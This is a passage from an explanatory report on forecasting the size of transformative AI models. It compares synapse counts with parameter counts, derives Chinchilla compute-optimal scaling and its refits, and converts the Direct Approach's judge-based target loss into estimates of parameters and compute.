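3. The number of adjustable strengths therefore limits what a brain can learn in the way that N limits a network, so a network with the brain's capacity needs about one parameter per synapse.

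There is good anatomical support for synapses having different strengths. *Synaptic transmission in supragranular layers of the human cortex* reviews evidence that they vary a lot in the size of the zone that releases chemical signals and in the stock of signal-carrying packets ready for release. Whether all of them learn is less certain. About a third of the synapses in the human fragment are inhibitory. If those were fixed and only the excitatory ones learned, a brain with 2 × 10^14 synapses would have about 1.3 × 10^14 adjustable strengths. (Inhibitory synapses can change too, so this correction is probably too large.)

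Synapses and parameters are more comparable as connection strengths than as measures of capacity. Parameter count (N) is a useful measure of a network's size partly because the networks in a scaling study have similar designs and training, but brains and language models differ in both.

### How many bits does each one hold?

If a synapse stored its strength very crudely, it would take several synapses to match one parameter. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) estimated how precisely synapses in the rat hippocampus store their strength. Occasionally a neuron's output fibre makes two synapses on the same branch of another neuron. Both synapses have been exposed to the same incoming signals and the same activity in the receiving neuron, so any difference in their size should come from imprecision. The paired synapses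 were very similar in size, while synapses overall varied about 60-fold. This allows about 26 distinguishable sizes, or log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits.

This estimate comes from a small number of synapse pairs in one region of a rat's brain, and it uses a synapse's size as a stand-in for its strength. It also describes how much information a synapse could store, which may be more than it actually stores.

A computer typically stores each parameter in 16 or 32 bits during training, but a trained network uses far fewer. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models on facts about invented people and found that the models could store about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, used random strings, which a model can learn only by memorising, and measured a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter.

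A synapse that stores 4.7 bits would be equivalent to 1.3 to 2.4 parameters, so 2 × 10^14 synapses would be equivalent to 2.6 to 4.7 × 10^14 parameters. If synapses could only switch between weak and strong, each would hold one bit, and at 3.6 bits per parameter the equivalent would fall to about 6 × 10^13 parameters.

These comparisons slightly undervalue a parameter relative to a synapse. The 4.7 bits measure how finely a single synapse can vary, while the 2 to 3.6 bits measure how much a whole trained network retains, divided by its number of parameters. Compared with the 16 bits used to store a parameter, 4.7 bits would make a synapse worth only 0.3 of a parameter. The brain's equivalent of the 2 to 3.6 bits would be the total it has learned divided by its number of synapses, which is much harder to measure.

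### Wiring and the complexity of neurons

Learning also adds and removes synapses, so the choice of which neurons to connect can carry information beyond a synapse's strength. Suppose experience selects a neuron's new partner from 1,000 nearby candidates. That choice carries log₂ 1,000 ≈ 10 bits, twice as much as the strength does. Together, they would give a synapse nearly 15 bits, equivalent to about four parameters. Genes, geometry and chance determine much of the wiring, so the learned part must be smaller. Some connections would also lower the number of parameters per synapse. Shapson-Coe and colleagues found rare pairs of neurons joined by up to 50 synapses, where an ordinary artificial network would use a single weight.

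Neurons also seem to do more than the weighted sums of an artificial network. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021), in *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, trained networks to reproduce a detailed simulation of one cortical neuron, which took five to eight layers. When they removed one type of receptor from the simulation, one hidden layer was enough.

This is a strong objection to treating a neuron as a weighted sum, but it mostly concerns computation. Extra machinery raises the equivalent N only if each neuron learns its own settings for it, and neurons of the same type could share most of the machinery and differ only in their synapses. If a neuron with 7,000 synapses also had an adjustable threshold and 50 branches with adjustable sensitivity, those settings would add less than 1 per cent to its parameter count. Raising N tenfold would require about 70,000 learned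 values per neuron. Complex neurons are therefore a bigger problem for Carlsmith's estimate of FLOP per spike than for the synapse count.

### Which synapses matter?

The abilities that would make an AI system transformative probably depend more on some parts of the brain than on others. Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues (2014), in *The elephant brain in numbers*, found that an African elephant has 257 billion neurons, three times as many as a person, but that 97.5 per cent of them are in the cerebellum. A large cerebellum evidently isn't enough to give an animal human abilities, so counting the whole brain can mislead. Excluding the cerebellum would barely change the human synapse count, though, because it has so few synapses.

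Leaving out parts of the cortex changes the count more, but still not by much. Tang and colleagues give averages of 58.5 trillion synapses for the frontal lobes, 47.4 trillion for the parietal, 36.5 trillion for the temporal and 22.1 trillion for the occipital, which mainly handle vision. A system that didn't need vision could do without the occipital lobes, leaving about 1.4 × 10^14 synapses in the neocortex. Counting only the frontal lobes would give about 6 × 10^13, but that is an extreme position, since planning draws on memory and perception.

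Comparing species also counts against using size alone to measure capacity. *Variation and convergence in the morpho-functional properties of the mammalian neocortex* reports 12 to 16 billion cortical neurons in humans and 6 to 11 billion in whales and elephants, so humans have only about 1.1 to 2.7 times as many. Either a modest increase in neurons adds a lot of capacity, or something else about the human brain matters a lot.

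### How much is redundancy?

A synapse in the cortex often fails to pass on a spike, and neurons that die are mostly not replaced, so a brain may use many synapses for a job that one parameter could do. If ten synapses did the job of one parameter, 2 × 10^14 synapses would be equivalent to 2 × 10^13 parameters.

The factor of ten is only an illustration, but there are signs that people can manage with fewer synapses than they have. In the frontal cortex, synaptic density falls by about a third from its peak in early childhood, while the child's abilities grow. The number of cortical neurons also varies by a factor of two or more among healthy adults, according to the studies in *The uniqueness of the human brain*. Neither fact proves that the extra synapses are useless, because removing the right synapses may be a form of learning, and having more neurons might help in ways these studies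 didn't measure.

Artificial networks have redundancy too. Researchers can often delete half of a trained model's weights and lose little performance. Redundancy therefore lowers the equivalent N only to the extent that brains have more of it than artificial networks do, and nobody has a good estimate of that difference.

### How far the corrections move N

The table below shows the effect of each adjustment on its own, starting from 2 × 10^14 synapses. The bit counts and lobe counts come from measurements, but the rows on one-bit synapses, wiring, complex neurons and noise are illustrative.

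| Assumption | Multiply by | Equivalent N |
|---|---|---|
| One synapse is worth one parameter | 1 | 2 × 10^14 |
| 4.7 bits per synapse, 2 bits per parameter | 2.4 | 5 × 10^14 |
| 4.7 bits per synapse, 3.6 bits per parameter | 1.3 | 3 × 10^14 |
| 1 bit per synapse, 3.6 bits per parameter | 0.28 | 6 × 10^13 |
| Wiring adds 10 bits to the 4.7, 3.6 bits per parameter | 4.1 | 8 × 10^14 |
| Each neuron learns ten values per synapse | 10 | 2 × 10^15 |
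| Only the frontal lobes count | 0.3 | 6 × 10^13 |
| Ten noisy synapses make one dependable weight | 0.1 | 2 × 10^13 |

Applying all three downward corrections together would give about 2 × 10^12 parameters, and applying the two largest upward ones would give about 8 × 10^15. The corrections are unlikely to all go the same way, so the right number is probably well inside that range. But the range spans nearly four orders of magnitude in parameters, which would mean more than seven in training compute at a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters.

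### Is a rough comparison good enough?

People who use the comparison usually claim only that the numbers of synapses and parameters should agree within a few powers of ten. Most of the objections above don't undermine that claim. A critic would have to identify an effect that changes N by a factor of a hundred or more, and showing that synapses are noisy or neurons are complicated isn't enough. The most promising candidate is probably data, because the brain learns from so little of it that it may need its synapses for something other than storing what it has learned.

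The other defence is that the brain is an existence proof. It has human abilities with about 2 × 10^14 adjustable connections, so that number must be enough. But this shows only that it is enough for a system that is organised and learns like a brain. A transformer of the same size might fall short, particularly if each synapse is equivalent to several parameters.

The existence proof also gives very little evidence about whether a smaller network could do the job. There is some force to the reply that brains use a lot of energy, so natural selection should have removed synapses that weren't needed. But selection was limited to living cells and a short lifetime of experience. The most efficient design under those conditions could have far more connections than an engineer would need with reliable hardware and much more data.

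So the existence proof alone gives forecasters more reason to expect a transformative model to be smaller than the brain than to be larger. It therefore can't justify Cotra's distribution, which puts roughly equal probability above and below the brain's size.

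## How does compute-optimal scaling choose a model size?

Forecasters who distrust the brain comparison can instead estimate model size from experiments on language models. For any fixed amount of training compute, some number of parameters gives the lowest loss. A smaller model is too limited to make good use of its data, and a larger one uses so much compute per token that it trains on too few tokens. Loss extrapolation uses this compute-optimal size, which is calculated from a formula with five fitted constants. The accuracy of the result depends on whether the formula holds for models far larger than those researchers fitted it to.

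### The formula

Hoffmann and colleagues describe the loss of a model with N parameters, trained on D tokens, as

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the loss that an ideal predictor would have. A/N^α is the extra loss from a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of data. The two extra losses make up the reducible loss. People usually call the formula the Chinchilla law, after a model the team trained to test it.

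The fitted values were E = 1.6934, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849. With these constants, ten times as many parameters would divide the parameter term by 2.2, and ten times as many tokens would divide the data term by 1.9. (The published paper rounds the exponents to 0.34 and 0.28. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, found the more precise values in comments in the paper's source files.)

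### Finding the best split

With compute fixed at C = 6ND, choosing N also settles D, because D = C/(6N). Substituting this into the law leaves a formula in N alone:

L = E + A × N^(−α) + B × (6N/C)^β

As N grows, the parameter term falls and the data term rises. The loss is lowest where the two changes cancel, so the next step is to differentiate with respect to N and set the result to zero:

−αA × N^(−α−1) + βB × (6/C)^β × N^(β−1) = 0

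Multiplying through by N, moving the negative term to the other side and writing D back in place of C/(6N) gives

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

To solve for N, replace D with C/(6N) again and collect the powers of N on one side:

N^(α+β) = (αA/βB) × (C/6)^β

Taking the root gives the compute-optimal size:

N_opt = G × (C/6)^a, where a = β/(α+β) and G = (αA/βB)^(1/(α+β))

The tokens follow from D = C/(6N):

D_opt = (1/G) × (C/6)^b, where b = α/(α+β)

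The condition αA/N^α = βB/D^β means that, at the best split of compute, one per cent more parameters would lower the loss by the same amount as one per cent more tokens. Both changes use the same extra compute, so moving compute from one to the other gains nothing. DeepMind's language model Gopher, with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens, was far from this balance. By the fitted law, its parameter term was 0.05 and its data term 0.22, and one per cent more tokens would have lowered its loss about three and a half times as much as one per cent more parameters.

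### When the ratio stays constant

Dividing D_opt by N_opt gives the tokens-per-parameter ratio:

D/N = (1/G²) × (C/6)^((α−β)/(α+β))

If α and β are equal, the exponent on C is zero and the ratio is the same at every budget. Multiplying N and D by the same number then shrinks both terms of the reducible loss by the same factor, so a model that was balanced before is still balanced. The best way to use more compute is therefore to increase N and D by the same factor.

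If α is larger than β, the parameter term shrinks faster than the data term. Growing parameters and tokens equally would then leave too much of the loss in the data term, so tokens have to grow faster, and the ratio of tokens to parameters rises with the compute budget. If β is larger, the ratio falls. With the fitted exponents, α = 0.3392 and β = 0.2849, the ratio rises by about 22 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. This increase is easy to overlook within one set of experiments, but over ten orders of magnitude the ratio grows more than sevenfold.

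### Three ways of measuring the best size

Hoffmann and colleagues trained models with about 70 million to over 16 billion parameters on 5 billion to 500 billion tokens. They estimated the compute-optimal model size in three ways.

- **Training curves.** They trained models of fixed sizes, each for four different lengths of time, and followed the loss throughout. At each of 1,500 amounts of compute, they picked the model with the lowest loss so far. A line through these winners gave a = 0.50.
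- **Fixed budgets.** They chose nine amounts of compute, from 6 × 10^18 to 3 × 10^21 FLOP, and at each one trained models of many sizes. Plotted against model size, the final losses formed a valley. They fitted a parabola to each valley to find its lowest point, and the lowest points gave a = 0.49.
- **Fitting the formula.** They fitted the five constants of the law to the final losses from both sets of experiments. The solution derived above then gave a = 0.46.

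The team repeated the fixed-budget experiment on another collection of web text, which gave a = 0.50, and on computer code, which gave a = 0.53. All of these exponents are close to one half, so the team concluded that parameters and tokens should grow in equal proportion.

The table shows their extrapolations. The FLOP column comes from the training-curve method.

| Parameters | FLOP | Tokens, training curves | Tokens, fixed budgets | Tokens, fitted formula |
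|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 million | 1.92 × 10^19 | 8.0 billion | 7.7 billion | 9.2 billion |
| 1 billion | 1.21 × 10^20 | 20.2 billion | 20.0 billion | 27.1 billion |
| 10 billion | 1.23 × 10^22 | 205.1 billion | 219.5 billion | 410.1 billion |
| 67 billion | 5.76 × 10^23 | 1.5 trillion | 1.7 trillion | 4.1 trillion |
| 175 billion | 3.85 × 10^24 | 3.7 trillion | 4.3 trillion | 12.0 trillion |
| 280 billion | 9.90 × 10^24 | 5.9 trillion | 7.1 trillion | 20.1 trillion |
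| 520 billion | 3.43 × 10^25 | 11.0 trillion | 13.4 trillion | 43.5 trillion |
| 1 trillion | 1.27 × 10^26 | 21.2 trillion | 26.5 trillion | 94.1 trillion |
| 10 trillion | 1.30 × 10^28 | 216.2 trillion | 292.0 trillion | 1,425.5 trillion |

(The text of the paper gives slightly higher figures for two of these models: 4.2 trillion tokens at 175 billion parameters and 6.8 trillion at 280 billion.)

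The 20-to-1 rule comes from the training-curve column, where the ratio stays between 20 and 22 in every row. The three methods nearly agree at 400 million parameters, a size the team had data for, but at 10 trillion parameters they give ratios of 22, 29 and 143. Cotra's central estimate assumes a model 30 times larger still, so applying the law to it means extrapolating further than the team did.

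### Chinchilla against Gopher

Hoffmann and colleagues tested their result at a larger scale. They estimated that the best model size for the compute DeepMind had used to train Gopher was 40 to 70 billion parameters. They then trained Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on 1.4 trillion tokens. It had a quarter of Gopher's parameters and more than four times its training data.

Chinchilla outperformed Gopher on almost every test. It scored 67.6 per cent on MMLU, a set of exam-style questions in 57 subjects, while Gopher scored 60.0 per cent. On BIG-bench, a collection of varied reasoning and language tasks, Chinchilla averaged 65.1 per cent against Gopher's 54.4 per cent and did worse on only four of 62 tasks. It also predicted text better on every part of the Pile, a large mixed collection of text, although the team warns that a model trained on so much more data may have seen some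 of the test text.

The comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of size, because the two training runs also used different optimisers (the algorithm that adjusts the parameters) and Chinchilla's training kept a more precise copy of the parameters. In smaller experiments, both changes lowered the loss. But in a closer comparison at 10^21 FLOP, a 2.8-billion-parameter model, the size the team recommended, beat a 4.7-billion-parameter model, the size earlier work recommended. Together, the two comparisons are good evidence that the large models of 2020 and 2021 had too many parameters for their training data. They are much weaker evidence for the exact ratio of tokens to parameters, since a ratio of 10 or 40 would also have been a big improvement on Gopher's, which was about 1.

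### Epoch's refit

The fitted formula's result in the table conflicts with the other two methods and with the way the team trained Chinchilla. At Gopher's budget, the formula gives about 40 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter (Besiroglu and colleagues put the ratio at about 70). Extrapolating loss still requires the formula, because only it predicts a loss for every N and D.

Besiroglu and colleagues, a group at Epoch that includes both authors of the 2023 loss-extrapolation method, tried to reproduce the fit. They didn't have the original data, so they recovered 240 of the training runs from a published chart, reading model size and compute from each point's position and the loss from its colour. They found two mistakes:

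- Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 looks harmless, but the exponent applies to a very large number. At 10^11 tokens it makes the data term about 13 per cent too large.
- The program that searched for the best constants stopped too early. Hoffmann and colleagues had averaged the errors over their training runs instead of adding them up, which made the total so small that the program treated its remaining improvements as negligible. They have confirmed this.

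The early stop also explains why the paper reported such a narrow range for *a*, from 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculate that estimating *a* that precisely would take about 600,000 training runs.

| | E | A | α | B | β | a |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original fit | 1.6934 | 406.4 | 0.3392 | 410.7 | 0.2849 | 0.46 |
| Refit | 1.8172 | 482.01 | 0.3478 | 2,085.43 | 0.3658 | 0.51 |

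The larger β mostly offsets the fivefold increase in B. At 10^11 tokens, E and the data term add up to 2.00 in the original fit and 2.01 in the refit. The two fits differ mainly in how much of that loss more data could remove. This difference matters little within the range of the experiments, but a great deal when extrapolating beyond it.

With the new constants, the best size at Gopher's budget is 72 billion parameters, with about 18 tokens per parameter. This agrees with the other two methods, which is a good reason to prefer the refit. However, the refit used data taken from a chart, with losses accurate only to about 0.01, and Besiroglu and colleagues left out five runs with very few tokens per parameter, which the formula fitted badly. With those five included, the best ratio is 25.6 tokens per parameter.

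### The three rules at 10^35 FLOP

A budget of 10^35 FLOP is about three times the medium-horizon median in Cotra's report. C/6 is then 1.67 × 10^34, and the three rules give:

- 20-to-1 rule: N = √(10^35/120) ≈ 2.9 × 10^16
- Original fit: N = 1.30 × (1.67 × 10^34)^0.4565 ≈ 5.4 × 10^15
- Refit: N = 0.120 × (1.67 × 10^34)^0.5126 ≈ 4.2 × 10^16

Dividing C/6 by each N gives the number of tokens.

| | Ratio at Gopher's budget | N at 10^35 FLOP | D at 10^35 FLOP | Ratio at 10^35 FLOP |
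|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-to-1 rule | 20 | 2.9 × 10^16 | 5.8 × 10^17 | 20 |
| Original fit | 59 | 5.4 × 10^15 | 3.1 × 10^18 | 560 |
| Refit | 18 | 4.2 × 10^16 | 4.0 × 10^17 | 9.6 |

The ratios from the two fits differ by a factor of three at Gopher's budget and by a factor of nearly 60 at 10^35 FLOP. The rounded exponents in the published paper give a ratio of about 1,130, twice that of the unrounded fit.

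For a fixed amount of compute C, the model size is N = √(C/6r), where r is the ratio, so a 60-fold difference in the ratio changes model size less than eightfold. All three rules give models with about 18 to 140 times Cotra's 3 × 10^14 parameters.

If the refit is right, a developer who followed the 20-to-1 rule at 10^35 FLOP would waste only about 5 per cent of the compute. A developer who followed the original fit would waste nearly three-quarters, because a model of the optimal size could reach the same loss with about 2.6 × 10^34 FLOP.

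These figures deserve little confidence because the largest budget in the fixed-budget experiments was 3 × 10^21 FLOP, more than 13 powers of ten below 10^35 FLOP. The refit has a standard error of 0.018 on a, so it is consistent with a = 0.5 and a constant ratio. If the ratio is right at 10^21 FLOP and a is off by up to one standard error, the ratio at 10^35 FLOP could be anywhere from about 3 to 30. Besiroglu and colleagues find that ratios from 4 to 40 fit their results at 10^26 FLOP and above.

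The relationship between compute and optimal model size may not be a power law. Hoffmann and colleagues noticed that the optimal size grew more slowly with compute among their larger models than among their smaller ones. They ignored this in their projections, but they point out that it could make the optimal models at large budgets even smaller than projected. The refit doesn't settle this, since it uses the same formula.

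### The allocation before Chinchilla

Kaplan and colleagues had reached a different answer in 2020. They found that N should grow as C^0.73 and D only as C^0.27, so a developer with ten times the compute should build a model more than five times larger but train it on only about twice as many tokens. At 10^35 FLOP, their formula gives around 10^20 parameters and 10^14 tokens, or a millionth of a token per parameter. (They didn't expect it to hold that far, and calculated that their equations would contradict each other at roughly 10^12 parameters.) Hoffmann and colleagues attributed the difference largely to how the earlier team scheduled its training, but *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, by Pearce and Song, attributes most of it to Kaplan's leaving embedding parameters out of the count, combined with the tiny size of many of the models. According to a table in *Resolving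 Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Kaplan's count misses 94 per cent of a 5-million-parameter model but only 8 per cent of a 900-million-parameter one, so the count grows faster than the model does. When Pearce and Song applied this count to the Chinchilla law, over the range of sizes in the earlier study, they got exponents for N of 0.74 to 0.78. They then trained five very small models and got 0.49 with all parameters counted and 0.74 without the embeddings.

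### Is 20 still the right ratio?

Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the Chinchilla paper's parameter counts don't match the model shapes listed beside them, with errors of up to 15 per cent. They repeated the fit with three versions of the counts, and the best ratio of training tokens to parameters stayed at about 20 each time. They then deliberately distorted the counts. Multiplying every count by the same number changed the ratio but not how it varied with compute, while adding the same number to every count made the ratio change as compute increased. An additive error affects small models most, as leaving out the embeddings does.

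This is reassuring about the arithmetic, but it reanalyzes the same 2022 training runs, so it can't show whether the ratio holds for other data or at larger scales.

*Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fixed-budget method also has a flaw. The method fits a parabola to the losses at each budget, but the true curve is only approximately a parabola. When α and β differ, one side of the curve is steeper than the other, so the lowest point of the fitted parabola differs from the true minimum. This happens even with noise-free data, and it gets worse if experimenters train too many models on one side of the minimum. The error is usually small, but it grows with extrapolation, and the method is popular with AI developers.

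Czech and colleagues applied the method to the experiments that Meta published for its Llama 3 models. At a budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP, it gave a token count about 60 per cent higher than a direct fit to the same data. With compute fixed, the model would be too small by a factor of about 1.6, and the ratio of tokens to parameters would be about 2.6 times too high. They estimate that this mistake would waste 6.5 per cent of the compute budget.

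Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues (2026), in *Skaling*, question the formula itself. The Chinchilla law adds the parameter term to the data term, so the benefit of extra data doesn't depend on the size of the model. They examined 404 existing training runs and found that it does: increasing both together lowers the loss by more than the separate effects would suggest. Their alternative raises the sum to a power:

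L = (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k + E

When k is 1, this is the Chinchilla law. For any given set of constants, k doesn't affect the best split between model size and data, because the split that minimizes the sum also minimizes its power. But fitting the new formula to data produces different values for the other constants. At the budgets of the largest current models, the best ratios of data to parameters under the two formulas differ by as much as 100-fold, which is a tenfold difference in model size when compute is fixed.

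The new formula predicted losses better than the old one in most of their tests. The evidence for using it to extrapolate is weaker. On three of their own runs, much larger than those they fitted, it cut the average error from 5.2 to 0.7 per cent, but on seven such runs from the other collection it cut the error only from 2.5 to 2.3 per cent. The largest of these models had 25 billion parameters.

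*Neural Scaling Universality* (2026) reaches a more convenient conclusion, that α and β are both one third. The ratio is then constant, and writing the two coefficients as c_N for parameters and c_D for data, the condition for the best split becomes

D/N = (c_D/c_N)³

A ratio of 20 would mean that c_D is about 2.7 times c_N. The paper finds that this fits both the Chinchilla data and the 404 runs that Videau and colleagues used. If the paper is right, extrapolation becomes much safer, because the ratio stays the same as compute grows. But the ratio depends on the cube of c_D/c_N, which makes it sensitive to details of the training set-up. Lowering c_D by 10 per cent would lower the ratio by 27 per cent.

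### Better data and different tokens

Data quality is one of those details. *Scaling Laws Revisited* (2025) adds a term for it to the Chinchilla law because a model can learn more from a billion good tokens than from a billion noisy or repetitive ones. Suppose each token in a carefully filtered collection is worth two ordinary tokens. With equal exponents, a ratio of 20 tokens per parameter falls to 10, and the same compute can train a model about 1.4 times larger.

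Some evidence suggests that higher-quality data lowers the best ratio. Besiroglu and colleagues cite a 2024 paper by Bi and colleagues at DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, which found this effect. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports ratios of about 10 to 12 on two newer collections of filtered web text, with no clear trend as compute increased. But different methods of selecting the data gave similar ratios, within the margin of error. If quality were the main reason for the drop from 20, choosing better data should have moved the ratio further. Other differences from the 2022 experiments, such as the design of the models, may explain part of the drop.

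The ratio also depends on the tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens, because developers can choose one that produces longer or shorter tokens. *Compute Optimal Tokenization* (2026) finds that the best number of bytes of text per parameter stays nearly constant across tokenizers, while the best number of tokens per parameter changes. If the best ratio is 20 tokens per parameter when tokens average four bytes, it would be 16 when they average five. A forecaster who applies a 2022 ratio to a future model therefore also assumes that its tokens will be about as long as they were in 2022.

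All these ratios are for a developer who can always get more fresh text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) drops that assumption and measures how much a repeated or paraphrased token is worth compared with a new one. In experiments on models of 14 million to 600 million parameters, the value of a reused token depended on model size and on how much reused text was already in the training data, and it levelled off as reuse increased. The paper concludes that the usual compute-optimal split is wrong across most of the range that matters in practice. At 10^35 FLOP, where even the refit needs 4 × 10^17 tokens, the supply of text could affect the best model size more than the choice between a ratio of 10 and a ratio of 20.

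## What model size does loss extrapolation imply for transformative AI?

Barnett and Besiroglu's method for choosing a target loss is known as the Direct Approach. They report only the compute a model would need to reach that loss, but the same calculation also gives the model's size. With their central guesses, the size is 2 to 4 × 10^15 parameters, about ten times the number of synapses in a human brain.

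### From a judge to a target loss

The method assumes that if experts can't tell a model's work from a skilled person's, the model is at least as good as that person. For example, if a model's programs were worse than a skilled programmer's, an expert could use the faults to tell them apart. But a model can also be good at a task and still be easy to tell apart from a person, as when a program plays Go superbly but nothing like a human player.

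Barnett and Besiroglu define a model's k-performance, or k, as the average number of tokens a judge must read to tell the model from a human expert. They illustrate it with chess, counting moves instead of tokens. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves to recognise the machine, the machine passes for a grandmaster in almost any single game, because very few games last that long.

The argument connecting k with loss starts with an ideal judge who knows the exact probability that a human writer and the model would each give every possible next token. If a human would write the next token with probability 0.03 and the model with probability 0.02, that token is slight evidence for a human author, worth ln(0.03/0.02) ≈ 0.41. The judge adds up these numbers, positive and negative, and stops when the total is large enough in either direction. Starting from even odds, 90 per cent confidence requires odds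 of 9 to 1, which is a total of ln 9 ≈ 2.2. Statisticians call this procedure a sequential probability ratio test.

The model's loss determines how quickly the evidence builds up. The lowest possible loss on human text is the text's entropy. The divergence is the model's additional loss because its probabilities differ from the human ones. Barnett and Besiroglu identify the entropy with E in the Chinchilla law and the divergence with the reducible loss, written ΔL below. When the judge is reading human text, ΔL is also the average evidence per token.

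A judge who stops at 90 per cent confidence is right nine times in ten, so the total evidence at that point averages 0.9 × 2.2 − 0.1 × 2.2 ≈ 1.76. Dividing this by ΔL, the evidence per token, gives the ideal judge's k = 1.76/ΔL.

Human judges need more text than that. The slowdown factor, s, is how many times more, and it can describe a judge who draws too weak a conclusion from each token or one who notices only a fraction 1/s of the evidence. Both give the same average:

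k ≈ 1.76 × s/ΔL

For a general confidence level γ, the 1.76 becomes (2γ − 1) × ln(γ/(1 − γ)). Rearranging the formula gives the target loss, ΔL ≈ 1.76 × s/k. The target is easier to reach with a worse judge, because a less accurate model can fool her for just as long.

### The central guesses

Barnett and Besiroglu asked their colleagues at Epoch for estimates of s and k and averaged the answers. They fitted a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) to each.

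| | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown (s) | 9.85 | about 53 | 289 |
| k, in tokens | 3,129 | about 21,000 | 141,714 |

Epoch AI's interactive version of the method uses nearly the same distributions and explains where the values of k come from. Epoch AI starts from the length of a scientific paper, reasoning that a model whose scientific work was indistinguishable from human work would probably be transformative. An average paper has 8.4 pages of 500 words, or about 5,600 tokens, so the median k is nearly the length of four papers. Epoch AI had no comparable starting point for s, which it calls perhaps the most subjective parameter in the model, because nobody had reliable data on how quickly trained judges can spot machine-written text.

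The medians give a target of

ΔL ≈ 1.76 × 53.4/21,060 ≈ 0.0045 nats per token

A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural. The two fits of the Chinchilla law give Chinchilla a reducible loss of 0.16 to 0.23 nats, 35 to 50 times that of the target model. An ideal judge would recognise Chinchilla after about ten tokens and the target model after about 390, less than a page of text.

### From target loss to model size

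At the compute-optimal split, αA/N^α = βB/D^β. The parameter term is therefore a fixed share of the reducible loss, β/(α+β), and the data term is the rest. Solving each for its unknown gives

N = [A(α+β)/(βΔL)]^(1/α)

D = [B(α+β)/(αΔL)]^(1/β)

With the original constants, the parameter term has to fall to 0.4565 × 0.0045 ≈ 0.00205, so

N = (406.4/0.00205)^(1/0.3392) ≈ 4 × 10^15

The results in the next table come from putting the paper's median guesses into these formulas, with three versions of the constants. None of these results appear in the paper.

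| Constants | N | D | Tokens per parameter | C = 6ND |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, rounded as published | 3.9 × 10^15 | 4.4 × 10^18 | 1,100 | 1.0 × 10^35 |
| Original, unrounded | 4.1 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^18 | 530 | 5.4 × 10^34 |
| Epoch's refit | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.2 × 10^16 | 11 | 2.6 × 10^32 |

The refit cuts training compute by a factor of about 200 compared with the unrounded original. Only a factor of two comes from model size, because the refit barely changes A and α. The other factor of 100 comes from training tokens. With the refit's larger β, the data term shrinks faster as D grows, so the model needs far less text to reach the same loss. The dispute over the constants therefore matters much less for forecasts of N than for forecasts of C.

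These sizes assume that the developer minimises training compute, but developers often prefer to train a smaller model for longer because it is cheaper to run. Under the refit, halving the model to 10^15 parameters would raise training compute by only about 25 per cent. Even with unlimited data, however, the parameter term must not exceed 0.0045, which requires at least about 3 × 10^14 parameters under the refit and 4 × 10^14 under the original fit. At the median guesses, a model with far fewer parameters than the brain has synapses could not reach the target, however much text it was trained on.

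### How much depends on s and k

Only the ratio k/s affects the target loss, so making k ten times larger or s ten times smaller lowers ΔL by the same factor of ten. N then has to grow by a factor of 10^(1/α), which is about 890 with the original constants and 750 with the refit. Training compute grows by a factor of nearly 3 million with the original constants and about 400,000 with the refit.

| k/s | Target ΔL | N, original | C, original | N, refit | C, refit |
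|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 39 | 0.045 | 4.6 × 10^12 | 1.9 × 10^28 | 2.6 × 10^12 | 6.4 × 10^26 |
| 390 | 0.0045 | 4.1 × 10^15 | 5.4 × 10^34 | 2.0 × 10^15 | 2.6 × 10^32 |
| 3,900 | 0.00045 | 3.6 × 10^18 | 1.6 × 10^41 | 1.5 × 10^18 | 1.1 × 10^38 |

The spread between these rows is well within the range of opinion at Epoch. If s and k are independent, the middle 70 per cent of the distribution for N runs from about 2 × 10^12 to 8 × 10^18 parameters with the original constants, and from 1 × 10^12 to 3 × 10^18 with the refitted ones. The lower ends are only about ten times the size of GPT-3.

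Small changes to the judge's task also affect N. If k were the length of one average paper instead of nearly four, N would fall to 9 × 10^13 with the original constants and 5 × 10^13 with the refit. If the judge had to be 99 per cent sure, with k and s unchanged, the 1.76 in the formula would rise to 4.5. The judge would need more evidence, so a less accurate model would pass, and N would fall by a factor of about 15.

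In his blog post *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett suggests narrowing down s by asking over what length of text Chinchilla can reason coherently, rather than by guessing how good judges are. With the original constants, Chinchilla's k is about 77 tokens if s is 10 and about 390 if s is 50. Someone who thinks Chinchilla could reason coherently over a tweet but not a short blog post should therefore put s between 10 and 50. A model that could do so over a whole paper would then need between 2 × 10^31 and 6 × 10^35 FLOP, and between 10^14 and 10^16 parameters. The compute range roughly matches Barnett's central estimate of 10^30 to 10^35 FLOP. He considers 10^40 FLOP a reasonable hard upper bound.

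This is probably a better way to choose s than a poll, because it uses the behaviour of a real model. But it tests whether the model's writing is coherent, while the formula is about whether an expert can recognise the writing as a machine's. An expert may still recognise a coherent blog post as machine-written from its style.

Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, tested how much these inputs change the forecast date. The interactive model available in May 2024 gave a median arrival date of 2033 for transformative AI. Raising k tenfold delayed it to 2057. Lowering the 10th and 90th percentiles of s from 6.6 and 433 to 5 and 100 delayed it to 2039, and lowering them to 2 and 5, which assumes very good judges, delayed it to 2076. Changes in the other direction had little effect because the model already assumed that the largest training run so far, about 10^25 FLOP,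 had not been enough.

### Is the slowdown constant?

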